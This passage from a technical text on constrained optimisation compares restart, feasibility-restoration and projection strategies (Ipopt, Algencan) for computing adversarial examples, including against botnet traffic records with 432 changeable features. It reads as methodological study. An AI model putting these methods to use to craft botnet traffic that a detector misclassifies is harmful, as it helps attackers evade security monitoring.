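Restarting from random points is the most general remedy. Andreani and colleagues report a problem with both a valid solution and an infeasible stationary point, on which Ipopt succeeded from 84 of 100 random starts and Algencan from all 100. At Ipopt's rate, three starts would all fail only 0.4 percent of the time. On another problem, 100 unknowns each had to equal 1 or −1, much like a choice between two loan terms. Algencan found the global solution from all 100 starts and Ipopt from none. These results are for the versions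 of the solvers available at the time.

Every restart takes as much computation as the first run, and the success rate for a new input is unknown. If each start has a 1 percent chance of success, 100 independent starts will all fail about 37 percent of the time, so repeated failures do not prove that an input is robust.

Feasibility restoration ignores the distance and minimises only the violation. This can help when minimising the distance kept the search away from the valid region. It cannot help at (∛4, ∛4) without a sideways push, because the squared violation has zero gradient there. Even when restoration succeeds, the valid adversarial example it finds is often not the closest, so a second search has to shorten the perturbation.

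Linear constraints don't need multipliers if the inner solver can project onto them exactly. The augmented Lagrangian then contains only the harder constraints, and Andreani and colleagues' theorems cover this case. On 18 small location problems, each solve took 0.10 to 0.32 seconds with projection onto the easy constraints, compared with 0.63 to 2.52 seconds with a multiplier for every constraint. The largest problem they solved by projection had about 3.1 million variables and 14.4 million constraints, and took 191 seconds.

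Those projections took little compute because each constraint involved only a few variables. For the botnet records, every inner step would require solving a quadratic program over 432 changeable features, but misclassification would then be the only constraint that needs a multiplier.
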